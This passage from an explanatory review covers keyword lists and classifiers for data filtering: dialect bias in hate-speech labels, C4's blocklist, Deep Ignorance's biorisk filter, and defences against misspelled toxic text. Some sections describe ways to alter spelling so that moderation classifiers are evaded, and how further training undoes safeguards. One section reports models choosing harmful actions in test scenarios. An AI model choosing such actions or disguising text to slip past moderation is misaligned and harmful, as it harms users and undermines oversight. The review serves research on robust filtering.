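The counterexamples cut the unevenness by 29% while barely affecting performance on ordinary comments. Adding random text made the unevenness slightly worse, so the benefit came from the choice of passages, not from having more data. However, most of the unevenness remained, and the method requires knowing which words need counterexamples. Wiegand and colleagues recommended the same method for the football tweets but warned that it would not completely fix that dataset, because the tweets contained many other misleading words.

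Newer network designs still needed such work. *SS-BERT* (2021) cites evidence that classifiers based on Google's BERT also gave identity terms too much weight and neglected the words around them. But counterexamples can make identity terms more important to the classifier. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) warns that this can produce false positives when people disclose their identity or report hate they have faced.

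### The case for keyword sampling

Researchers search by keyword because abuse is rare. Wiegand and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. The Hatebase search yielded 1,430 hateful tweets from about 25,000. Finding as many in a random sample would require reading about 48,000 tweets at the 3% rate and 1.4 million at the 0.1% rate. With three readers per tweet, the lower rate would require over 4 million judgements.

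None of the six datasets in the comparison was a purely random sample. The Wikipedia collection added comments by users blocked for personal attacks. The random Twitter collection of 2018 added tweets that had a negative tone and contained Hatebase terms, so even this dataset depended partly on keywords.

The effort a keyword search saves depends on the words chosen. When Razo and Kübler selected Wikipedia comments with a broad list of controversial topics, the share of abuse fell from 9.5% to 6.2%. In the Civil Comments data, selecting comments that mentioned "Trump" raised the share from 8.1% to 13.6%. Davidson and colleagues advised anyone who must use a list to choose a short one with few false matches. In the invented example, a shorter list might match 200 harmful posts and 100 harmless ones. About 67% of its matches would be harmful, up from 30%, but it would miss 300 harmful posts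 instead of 200.

A compromise is to read the matches and a random sample of everything else. In the example, readers could label the 1,000 matching posts and 1,000 of the 9,000 others. They would expect to find about 22 harmful posts in the second group. Each of these represents nine posts, which gives an estimate of 200 harmful posts without a listed term, with a margin of error of about 80. The keyword rule's estimated recall would then be between 52% and 71%. This takes twice as much reading as labelling the matches alone, but a fifth as much as labelling the whole site.

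Posts labelled this way also make a proper test set, as long as the developers keep them out of training. Against these labels, the classifier that scored 100% by copying the keyword rule would have a precision of 30%. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, had people record which identities each comment in a large test set mentioned. Developers can use such a set to compare a classifier's scores on real comments about different groups, instead of relying on template sentences.

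### Relabelling by people and by language models

Adding randomly sampled posts to a dataset won't help if annotators mislabel them. Sap and colleagues tested whether better instructions would change how workers labeled tweets in African American English. When asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, workers given no information about dialect or race answered "yes" 42.5% of the time. The share fell to 33.1% when the instructions identified the dialect, and to 30.1% when they prompted workers to consider the writer's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

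Labels also depend on who rates the posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, adds that they were less likely to rate anti-black language as toxic. The raters' own race did not affect their ratings of the dialect. The 2021 study recommends raters who speak the dialect or who know that its typical words are not toxic in themselves.

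Annotators with expertise in abuse still need to know the dialect they are labeling. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites evidence that experts and paid online workers have similar biases. The 2019 audit by Davidson and colleagues covered five datasets, including one with labels from feminist and anti-racist activists. The classifier trained on that dataset still marked 2.3% of black-aligned tweets as sexist, compared with 1.2% of white-aligned ones.

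*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that even perfect labels may not be enough to prevent bias, because abuse and dialect can still occur together more often in the data than they do elsewhere. It proposes adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the dialect from the classifier's internal values. The classifier learns to label abuse while keeping as much information about dialect as possible out of those values.

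Many developers now use large language models to label data, which costs much less than paying people. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 relabel seven hate-speech datasets and trained new classifiers on the new labels. These classifiers had a higher false-positive rate for tweets in African American English than for those in standard American English. Naming the dialect in the instructions, which had made human workers more lenient, made the language models label even more of the African American English tweets as abusive.

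*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. Eighteen of them rated texts in African American English as more toxic than texts in standard English, and all 19 rated their tone as less professional. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that changing only the dialect of a text changed whether models labelled it positive or negative in 15% to 53% of cases.

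Similar errors affect chatbot training. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible answers, to teach a chatbot which answers people prefer. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on texts in African American English.

These recent studies concern dialect, so they don't show whether language models would make the football mistake. One of them, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), does connect the dialect errors to particular words. It compared emotion classifiers with the judgements of African American readers who were fluent in the dialect. Among tweets that these readers did not consider angry, SpanEmo, a popular classifier, detected anger in 25% of those in general American English and 60% of those in African American English. Anger labels from the models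 and from readers outside the community were more strongly associated with profanity than the fluent readers' labels were.

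## Word lists that filter language-model training data: C4 and Deep Ignorance

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a large language model is trained to predict each next token in hundreds of billions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages. People can read every tweet in a dataset of 25,000, but they can't read this much text, so developers have to choose the pages by program, and some have used word lists to do it. C4, a collection of web pages archived in 2019, left out any page that contained even one listed word. In Deep Ignorance, a project from 2025, a word list only picks out documents for a classifier to check.

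### C4: one word removes the page

Google trained its T5 language model on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, which started as the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a web archive. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) describe the rules used to filter it in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The rules removed lines with fewer than three words or no punctuation mark at the end. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector was less than 99% sure were in English. They also removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive words.

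The list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which says it uses the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. Shutterstock calls the contents subjective and gives its test for an entry as "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" If a filter for search suggestions blocks a harmless word, the user loses one suggestion and can still type the word. In C4, the same mistake removed the whole page, regardless of its length or what the word meant there.

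Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the word list, which shows how much text the list removed.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other rules | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All rules | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed 30 million pages. That was 7.6% of the pages that had survived the other rules, but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining ones about 430. Pages about sex may simply be longer than most, but a long page also has more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose listed words turned up at random, once in every 10,000 words of innocent text. The chance that a page of n words contained at least one would be:

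P(at least one) = 1 − 0.9999ⁿ

This gives 3.9% for a page of 400 words and 13% for a page of 1,400. These figures are only illustrative because real words cluster by subject, but any rule that needs only one match is more likely to flag long pages than short ones.

### Which pages C4 lost

Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 pages that the list had removed and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, health, law or politics. Most of the removed text was evidently not pornography, but some of it may still have been offensive, so the other 69% of pages were not necessarily all false positives.

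The researchers then used PMI, the measure used to find the football problem, to see which of 22 kinds of identity term were most closely tied to removal. Terms for sexual orientation ranked highest, above racial and ethnic terms. In samples the researchers read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were non-offensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Each sample had only 50 pages, so each figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. By that standard, the list was right about most of these pages, but it also removed harmless text on a subject where such text was already mixed with a lot of pornography.

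For dialect, Dodge and colleagues used the same kind of statistical model as Davidson and colleagues did in their 2019 audit of Twitter datasets.

| Dialect assigned to the page | Share removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

The model was trained on tweets and classifies dialect by vocabulary. If an obscene word makes it more likely to label a page as African American English, part of the gap comes from the measurement. The audit doesn't separate that effect from the list's real effect on speakers of the dialect.

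C4 has so little African American English mainly because of the web archive or the earlier rules, not the word list. Only 0.07% of its pages, about 256,000, are in the dialect. If the list removed 42%, there were about 440,000 before, which is still only 0.11% of the pages that had passed the other rules. Losing almost half of so few pages mattered more than losing 6% of a dialect with hundreds of millions of pages, which would still leave plenty to learn from.

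Dodge and colleagues expected models trained on such data to work less well on text by and about these groups, for example in translation or search, but they did not test this by training models with and without the list. They recommended that developers stop using blocklists to filter web text.

The list also let offensive text through. According to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, the Washington Post found a considerable amount of pornography in C4 and more than 72,000 uses of one listed word. The published rule should have removed every use of that word, so the list or the matching code probably differed from the description. The Post also found pages from sites associated with white supremacists, who can set out their views without obscenities. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, likewise found hate speech and sexually explicit pages in Common Crawl even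 after filtering.

C4's design is now mostly of historical interest, though it had successors. mT5, a multilingual version of T5, was trained on 6.3 trillion tokens from a similar pipeline, according to *CCpdf* (Turski, 2023). Another multilingual collection attaches quality annotations to its documents. A more recent English collection, DCLM, uses a trained model to select pages for quality and diversity, and FLUX keeps word lists only for web addresses. Several leading AI companies have mentioned filtering harmful material out of their pretraining data, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out that none had published precise details of what they removed, how, or how much.

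### Deep Ignorance: a list in front of a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied models that anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of further training usually undo any safeguard that the developer added at the end of the original training. The researchers wanted to know whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had never read the dangerous material.

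Deep Ignorance used the subject matter of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, as a stand-in for that material. Experts wrote the test's questions about biology that is related to weapons but is not itself dangerous. Below, "target documents" are documents on these subjects. They take the place of the harmful texts in earlier sections.

The researchers first built the list from scientific papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. The main text describes 24,453 papers, but an appendix narrows this to the 15,231 in the training portion. The language model Llama 3.3 extracted from each paper scientific keywords that were unlikely to appear in general text. The researchers then asked it to confirm that each keyword was relevant to biological risk on its own. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labelled collection were in target papers. The final list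 had 6,178 terms. The 40% rule still admits terms that occur mostly in ordinary biology, and some entries are everyday laboratory vocabulary.

Next, a program searches every document for the listed terms. Documents with enough matches are escalated, meaning they go on to the classifier. The paper gives the threshold as "two or more" terms in the overview, in the detailed description and twice in the appendix, but one sentence exempts every document that doesn't contain "more than two". "Two or more" is very likely the actual rule, because it appears four times. The two versions differ only for documents with exactly two terms.

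Either version is much less strict than C4's. If listed terms appeared at random, on average once every 10,000 words, a 1,400-word page would have a 13% chance of containing at least one but only a 0.9% chance of containing at least two.

In the third step, the escalated documents go to a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a newer relative of Google's BERT that can process 8,192 tokens at once, on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the original target documents were scientific papers, but the web also contains news, lectures and exam questions, so they had a language model rewrite papers in those forms. They also added web pages that Llama had labelled.

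In the last step, the program removes every document that scores above the threshold. ModernBERT reads a long document in chunks, and the program removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1 because they preferred removing too much to missing harmful text. As a result, even a chunk rated almost certainly harmless can get a document removed.

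### What the models actually read

Deep Ignorance's word list flagged 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents, about 34.5 million, for further review. C4's list removed a similar share, 7.6%.

For the two filtered models that the paper mainly discusses, the researchers removed all 34.5 million of those documents using the list alone, much as C4's makers did. They used ModernBERT for only one of the two models, and only on the data for the final stage of training, a smaller collection with a higher share of scientific text and practice questions. The list flagged 9.36% of the documents in that collection. ModernBERT cleared almost half of those, so the researchers removed only 4.96% of the collection's documents. For comparison, they also trained models using both the list and ModernBERT to filter the data for every stage of training.

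O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the whole filtering pipeline, used at both stages of training, added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Generating synthetic training examples for the classifier accounted for about half of that. Running ModernBERT on the escalated documents added only about 0.25%. The estimate leaves out the search for listed terms, which runs on ordinary processors and takes very little computation.

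By these figures, running ModernBERT on every document would have taken roughly 2.9% of the training computation. That estimate is probably too high, because escalated documents are likely to be longer than average. The language model was small, at 6.9 billion parameters, and the percentage would be lower for a larger model trained on the same text. A developer with enough computation for the training run could probably run ModernBERT on every document and skip the word list.

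### Why the list limits the whole pipeline

There is a good reason to consider that expense. The pipeline removes a target document only if both stages catch it. If the list has recall r₁, and the classifier has recall r₂ on the target documents that the list sends it, the recall of the whole pipeline is:

r = r₁ × r₂

A list with a recall of 0.90 escalates 900 of 1,000 target documents. A classifier with a recall of 0.95 on those 900 then removes 855 and clears 45 by mistake. Overall recall is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, lower than that of either stage.

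Of the 145 target documents that get through, 100 never reached the classifier because the word list missed them. Even a perfect classifier would raise overall recall only to 0.90. Raising the list's recall to 0.99 would bring overall recall to 0.94 with the classifier unchanged. The first stage therefore has to flag documents liberally, like the small classifiers that OpenAI runs in front of its reasoning model.

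On paper, the list in Deep Ignorance is generous enough. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on labelled documents they had kept out of training.

| Test documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted papers and rewritten versions | 98.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, with labelled web pages added | 98.2% | 44.0% |

The paper's accuracy table covers only the word list, so readers can't use it to calculate the combined recall of both stages. With a first-stage recall of 98%, the pipeline could catch at most 98% of target documents.

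Even the 98% may not hold for the web. The list had already flagged every web page in the second test, so none of them could count as a miss. Consistent with this, the list missed about 194 target documents in each test. The keyword datasets in the last section had the same flaw, because people read only the matches. Here the flaw also made the list's precision look worse than it would on a random sample, since every harmless web page in the test was a false positive by design.

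The rewritten papers don't fill the gap either. When the researchers asked the language model to rewrite a paper as a lecture, they told it to keep all the technical terminology, so the listed terms were likely to survive. A real lecturer might explain the same technique in everyday words. The resulting document could contain none of the listed terms, and then it would not reach any later stage.

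O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure accuracy on the pretraining data because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They argue that recall must have been high, since the filtered models did so badly on WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable evidence for the subjects the test covers, but its questions are based on papers from the same collection that supplied the list, so the test favours the list. Running ModernBERT on a random sample of the 375 million documents that passed would take little compute and would find at least some of the plain-language documents, if there are any.

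### Effect on the model

The researchers trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text filtered with different combinations of filters. They tested the models on two versions of WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice version left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the other version, the model didn't see the choices together, and the researchers checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing scores about 25% on either version. The last column is the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

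| Pretraining filter | Final-stage filter | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filters lowered the score on separate answers to about chance. With around 1,000 questions in each version, differences of two or three points between the filtered models could easily be accidental. The models whose filters used ModernBERT were trained on many documents that the list would have removed, but they showed no measurably greater knowledge of the target biology than the model filtered with the list alone. Removing those extra documents therefore had no detectable safety benefit in this experiment.

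The filtering also did little detectable harm to general ability. The higher general scores in the middle rows come mostly from one test, in which the model guesses the last word of a passage. On the other three tests, the five models' averages are within one point of each other.

The filtered models resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of target text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards had withstood. But when the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the models answered questions about it well. Filtering would therefore not stop a model from using dangerous text that it finds through a search tool.

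O'Brien and colleagues also looked at random examples of what the list and ModernBERT had removed together. Many were papers on virology, medicine and public health, as intended. Others were plainly false positives:

- a news report on how the pandemic affected oil prices
- a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid-19
- a programmer's question about protecting software from copying
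- an English sentence about drought monitoring, with its French translation

The first two resemble the football tweets. Target documents often discuss the pandemic, and both stages seem to have treated the subject as evidence that a document was a target. Deep Ignorance suggests that translations caused trouble because ModernBERT had learned only from English text. It acknowledges that its filters probably have high false-positive rates.

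### Three other filters

Other projects have struck the balance between recall and precision differently, depending on what a mistake would cost.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model behaves worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. The researchers used a word list in two parts, one for general discussion of AI and one for unfriendly intelligent machines and other non-human characters. The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, and they replaced those documents with repeats of ones they had kept. A broad list suited this experiment because missed stories about AI would have made the comparison less clear, while wrongly removed pages were easy to replace.

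In invented scenarios that offered one acceptable and one harmful action, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out almost a tenth of the data reduced this to 31%. Another model, trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about AI behaving well, chose the harmful action only 9% of the time, although those documents made up only about 1% of its training text.

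Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did without a word list. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and had a classifier rank every document by its medical content. They then removed the highest-ranked documents until these made up 20% of all tokens. This fixes the amount removed in advance and lets precision fall where it may. If a share s of the text is medical, and the filter removes a share c of the text with recall r, then:

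precision = r × s / c

Suppose 10% of the text is medical. A filter that removes 20% of the text can catch all the medical text, but at least half of what it removes is not medical. A filter that removes 5% could have perfect precision but would catch at most half of the medical text.

Glarou and Jaggi used both cuts. They removed the top 20%, where recall matters more. They also took examples from the top 5%, where nearly every document should be medical, for extra training steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. A false positive in the top 5% would do more damage, because the model would actively unlearn something harmless. For their largest model, with about a billion parameters, relearning the medical text after both steps took 20 times as much further training as after filtering alone.

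A third project used a word list for counting. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the technology company Cisco looked for computer-security questions in public datasets used to train chatbots. Keywords and regular expressions made the first selection, and ModernBERT sorted prompts into topics. Security questions made up an estimated 0.20% to 1.79% of each of the eight datasets. Because the list wasn't used to filter training data, errors could only lower or raise the estimate, and the researchers had less reason to favour recall. But the count would still miss a security question phrased without any of the expected words.

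### When over-removal is worth the price

Over-removal is easiest to justify when a developer can't correct a miss later, as when a model has been released publicly and nobody can recall the copies. Losing an innocent document about virology is minor by comparison, especially if similar documents remain. This argument depends on the filter preventing the harm, and whether it does seems to vary with the kind of harm.

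O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as facts found in a small number of scientific papers, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests. A model can pick up those tendencies without seeing particular documents. Earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from one of those studies. The filtered model resisted further training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and when the prompt contained examples of harmful answers, it produced such answers much more often than the unfiltered one did.

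Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI improved a general tendency, which complicates this distinction. However, they measured what a model chose when nobody was trying to manipulate it, which is an easier test. If the distinction is broadly right, the case for C4's list was weak from the start, because the list removed a fifth of the tokens to prevent the kind of behaviour that filtering controls least well.

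Filtering also harms some users more than others. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much worse their largest model predicted correct answers after filtering alone. Its loss, where higher is worse, rose by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. The filter targeted medicine and not biology, yet the loss for biology rose about a third as much. A biology student would be affected by this, while the average user would notice almost nothing. General tests like those in Deep Ignorance can easily hide such damage.

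Specialists can recover some of the knowledge that filtering removes. A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company running its own model could give trusted users access to a database of the removed knowledge. A biologist could then use the model with papers it was not trained on. Such a database would not help speakers of African American English, because a model trained on too little of a dialect needs to learn the dialect itself. These speakers also posed none of the risk that the filter addressed, and they had no say in the word list, which a photo company had written for its search box.

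A second stage, in which a classifier checks the pages the list flags, could have kept many of their pages. C4's list removed 30 million pages, slightly fewer than the 34.5 million that Deep Ignorance's list flagged in pretraining. Classifying those 34.5 million with ModernBERT took about 0.2% of the computation for training a small model. In 2019, C4's makers had no comparable classifier that could run with so little computation. A developer adding this stage now would have to choose the classifier's training data carefully. A classifier trained on the Hatebase tweets would probably remove many of the same pages, because training on those tweets also teaches it to treat the dialect as a sign of offence.

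## Experiments on altered spelling in token-based classifiers

The Deep Ignorance filters removed harmless news about the pandemic because they relied on particular words. Classifiers that rely on particular words can also miss harmful text when someone changes the spelling of those words. Since 2019, researchers have measured how many harmful texts get through this way and tested several remedies. Most help, but they add computation or reduce accuracy on ordinary text.

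### Toxicity classifiers in 2019

Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, tested how well classifiers catch toxic comments written to avoid detection. They assumed the writers can't see the classifier's scores but can download public collections of labelled comments.

Using one such collection of about 1.8 million comments, they calculated how strongly each word was associated with toxicity and listed the top 50,000. A program then altered the listed words in the test comments, choosing at random for each word whether to reorder its inner letters, swap in similar-looking characters, or substitute a word with similar spelling. It also added distractors, harmless passages repeated from the same comment.

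To check that the changes had not made the comments unreadable, ten people rated the toxicity of 200 comments, half of them toxic. Nobody saw both versions of the same comment. The raters found the original more toxic than the altered version in 14% of cases, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The share may have been higher among the toxic comments, because the harmless ones could not become much less toxic.

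The researchers tested four classifiers on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and on tweets. The table gives each classifier's recall.

| Classifier | Units it reads | Wikipedia, original | Wikipedia, altered | Twitter, original | Twitter, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | whole words | 82.2% | 34.4% | 62.1% | 24.6% |
| fastText | words and groups of letters | 90.2% | 48.5% | 63.3% | 35.0% |
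| ELMo | characters | 88.7% | 56.9% | 59.6% | 35.0% |
| BERT | WordPiece tokens | 91.4% | 60.4% | 72.1% | 34.2% |

Recall fell by more than half for logistic regression on both datasets and for BERT on Twitter. The Twitter figures are less precise because that test set had only 860 tweets, most of them inoffensive.

Logistic regression gives each word in its vocabulary a weight, so a word outside that vocabulary adds nothing to the score. BERT still receives tokens for an altered word, but they are often pieces with no learned connection to abuse. In a separate run, altered spelling alone reduced BERT's recall on the Wikipedia comments from 91.4% to 60.8%. Distractors, which dilute the evidence but leave the toxic word unchanged, reduced it only to 88.2% on their own.

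ELMo builds its representation of a word from the characters, yet it also lost more than a third of its recall. Kurita and colleagues concluded that access to characters isn't enough unless the model is also trained on altered words. The classifiers' training data contained few such words because the comments came from sites with no toxicity filter, where writers had no reason to disguise anything. A common disguise can itself become evidence of toxicity. Four of the 100 entries most closely associated with toxicity were partly censored swear words.

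### Recovering a word from its letters and context

Kurita and colleagues proposed the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder, a network that learns to restore altered words. They trained it to predict the original words in ordinary web text and online comments after a program had altered 70% of the words and hidden another 10% at random.

If the network receives the vet's sentence from the first section with "kitten" misspelled as "kiten", one part of it reads the letters and produces a list of values that should be close to those for similarly spelled words, including "kitten" and "kite". Later layers combine these values with those of the neighbouring words. "Claws" makes "kitten" much more likely than "kite", while "wind" and "string" would make "kite" more likely. Context also helps when the altered form is a real word, which a spelling checker would not correct.

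The classifier receives the denoiser's internal values, combined with ordinary fastText embeddings, rather than a corrected sentence, so it can still account for both possible readings of an ambiguous word. The developer must know what kinds of alteration to expect, but not which words people will alter.

The next table shows the results on altered text, with and without altered examples in the classifier's training data. The precision figures follow from the published recall and F1 scores. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold.

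| Classifier | Altered text in training | Wikipedia recall | Wikipedia precision | Wikipedia AUC | Twitter recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | no | 60.4% | 59% | 0.901 | 34.2% |
| Denoiser | no | 59.7% | 60% | 0.918 | 38.8% |
| Average of both | no | 72.5% | 50% | 0.921 | 40.4% |
| BERT | yes | 76.5% | 51% | 0.940 | 44.6% |
| Denoiser | yes | 73.3% | 51% | 0.932 | 59.6% |
| Average of both | yes | 79.9% | 52% | 0.942 | 60.4% |

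On its own, the denoiser caught slightly more than BERT when the researchers altered only the spelling (64.2% against 60.8% on Wikipedia), but distractors lowered its detection rate more than BERT's.

Averaging the two models' scores raised recall on Wikipedia to 72.5%, but precision fell to 50% and AUC barely changed. Most of the gain in recall therefore came from flagging more comments, both harmful and harmless. Lowering the threshold would have had a similar effect. Averaging helped more clearly after both models had trained on altered text, when recall rose by more than three points with no loss of precision.

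### Training on altered text

The simplest of these remedies is training on altered text, in which the developer alters words in the training examples but keeps the labels, so the classifier learns that the new tokens can also signal abuse. This training raised BERT's recall on altered Wikipedia comments from 60.4% to 76.5%, still well below its 91.4% on the originals.

Training on artificial errors also made BERT less accurate on unaltered comments. On the original Wikipedia comments, recall fell slightly, to 90.4%, and precision fell from 55% to 51%, which means BERT wrongly flagged about 15% more harmless comments. On the original tweets, precision fell from 74% to 64%. Kurita and colleagues suggest that the models had adapted too closely to the artificial errors. A classifier that has learned to treat odd letter combinations as a sign of abuse may well flag more harmless comments that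 contain typing mistakes.

The test also favoured this method because it used the same word list and the same three kinds of change for training and testing, whereas a real attacker can choose other words. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, assumed an attacker who knows how the detector works. In their test on tweets about news events, changes to letters fooled an ordinary BERT classifier 56.9% of the time, and 50.6% of the time after it was trained on altered examples.

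### Normalising characters

A developer can also clean up the text before tokenising it. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes rules for replacing variant characters with their usual forms. For example, these rules can turn the wide Latin letters common in East Asian text into ordinary ones. Yu, Jiang and colleagues apply them before classifying chat messages in *Calling the Bluff* (2026). This normalisation takes very little computation and seldom changes a message's meaning.

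Normalisation also leaves most misspellings unchanged. "Kiten" contains only standard letters, so there is nothing to replace. Similar-looking letters from different alphabets also stay distinct, because they are separate letters in their own languages. A developer can merge them with a custom table, but a careless table would damage text in Greek or Russian. Yu and colleagues didn't test their classifier without normalisation, so the effect of normalisation on their results is unknown.

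### Correcting words or imitating the tokeniser

Normalisation can also change whole words. A system called RobEn groups words with their likely misspellings and replaces everything in a group with the group's most frequent word, so "kiten" and "kitten" produce the same tokens. But "kiten" is also one letter away from "kite". If "kitten" and "kite" end up in the same group, the system replaces the rarer word even when the writer spelled it correctly, and the classifier can't distinguish the two.

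In *MockingBERT*, Jezabek and Singh (2022) tried to avoid this loss by replacing the tokeniser with a neural network that imitates it. The network reads a text one character at a time, estimates whether a token ends at each character, and produces an embedding for each token it finds. The embeddings go straight into an existing BERT classifier, which needs no retraining.

The researchers trained the network on 64,000 sentences from books, using the original tokeniser and its embeddings to produce the target embeddings for each sentence. A program then added, deleted or swapped letters, or changed the spaces between words, while the targets stayed essentially the same. Given "kiten", the network should therefore produce something close to BERT's embedding for "kitten". It can also produce an embedding that lies between those of two words, whereas RobEn has to choose one word.

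The tests of RobEn and MockingBERT used classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. An attack program altered up to ten informative words in each review, trying several changes to each word and keeping the one that most reduced the classifier's confidence. The table shows BERT's accuracy with the better of two RobEn versions and with the general-purpose version of MockingBERT.

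| Reviews | Defence | Original text | Letters altered | Letters and spaces altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb films | none | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% |
| IMDb films | RobEn | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% |
| IMDb films | MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% |
| Stanford film sentences | none | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
| Stanford film sentences | RobEn | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| Stanford film sentences | MockingBERT | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
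| Yelp businesses | none | 95.2% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| Yelp businesses | RobEn | 90.4% | 86.4% | 71.0% |
| Yelp businesses | MockingBERT | 95.2% | 88.6% | 89.8% |

RobEn gave the best protection on the Stanford sentences when the attack changed only letters, but it lowered the score on the original text by almost 16 points. It gave little or no protection against changes to the spaces, which its designers had not planned for. MockingBERT lowered the score on original text by at most about five points and worked about equally well with and without changes to the spaces. Each test used 500 texts, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

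MockingBERT did much worse when the classifier had to choose between five ratings. On the Stanford sentences, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 56.2% to 5.8%, and MockingBERT raised it only to 10.8%. The longer Yelp reviews were easier to protect, probably because they still contain enough evidence of the rating after ten words are altered. A short threat may be more like a Stanford sentence, but Jezabek and Singh didn't test harmful content.

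### Varying the token splits

Steger and colleagues kept the tokeniser and its vocabulary but varied how they split words during training. They sometimes gave the model "kit" and "ten" instead of the single token "kitten", so that it would learn that both sequences stand for the same word.

The details of the random splitting mattered. An existing method splits a token in two, then may split the pieces again. It can't produce every possible split, and it produces some more often than others. The researchers devised Uniform-K, which makes all splits of the text with a chosen number of cuts equally likely.

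They tested the methods on the puzzles about letters inside words that had produced the 29.8% loss described in the first section. Using the older method with a small amount of random splitting in the final stage of training reduced the loss to 11.7%, and five times as much splitting reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on ordinary splits stayed about the same, and the trained model took no longer to run.

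The researchers also searched for the most damaging way to split each question. These splits cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 94% to 6.1%. After training with Uniform-K, accuracy fell to 69.6%.

Another approach needs less compute. It leaves the model unchanged and puts ten solved examples with random splits in the prompt. On the letter puzzles, this raised a larger Llama model's accuracy on randomly split questions from 70.3% to about 82%. The gains on general tests were mostly small.

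Steger and colleagues also derived a mathematical limit on the damage from changed splits. For each input, take the largest change in the model's output that any permitted split can cause. The average of these changes over all inputs is at most:

√2 × ‖W‖ × (d / (d − 1))² × C₁C₂ × √k

Here k is the greatest permitted distance between the usual token sequence and the altered one, d is the number of values in each embedding, and ‖W‖ measures the size of the embedding weights. C₁C₂ reflects how sensitive the network's attention layer is to changes in its input. The limit grows with the square root of k, so quadrupling k only doubles the limit.

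The proof assumes a transformer with a single layer, embeddings of limited size, and activation functions whose output never changes by more than their input. Real language models have many layers. The formula also has no term for random splitting, which can lower the limit only by making the weights smaller or the attention layer less sensitive. The researchers found some evidence for such an effect, because embeddings for different splits of the same token were closer together after training with random splits.

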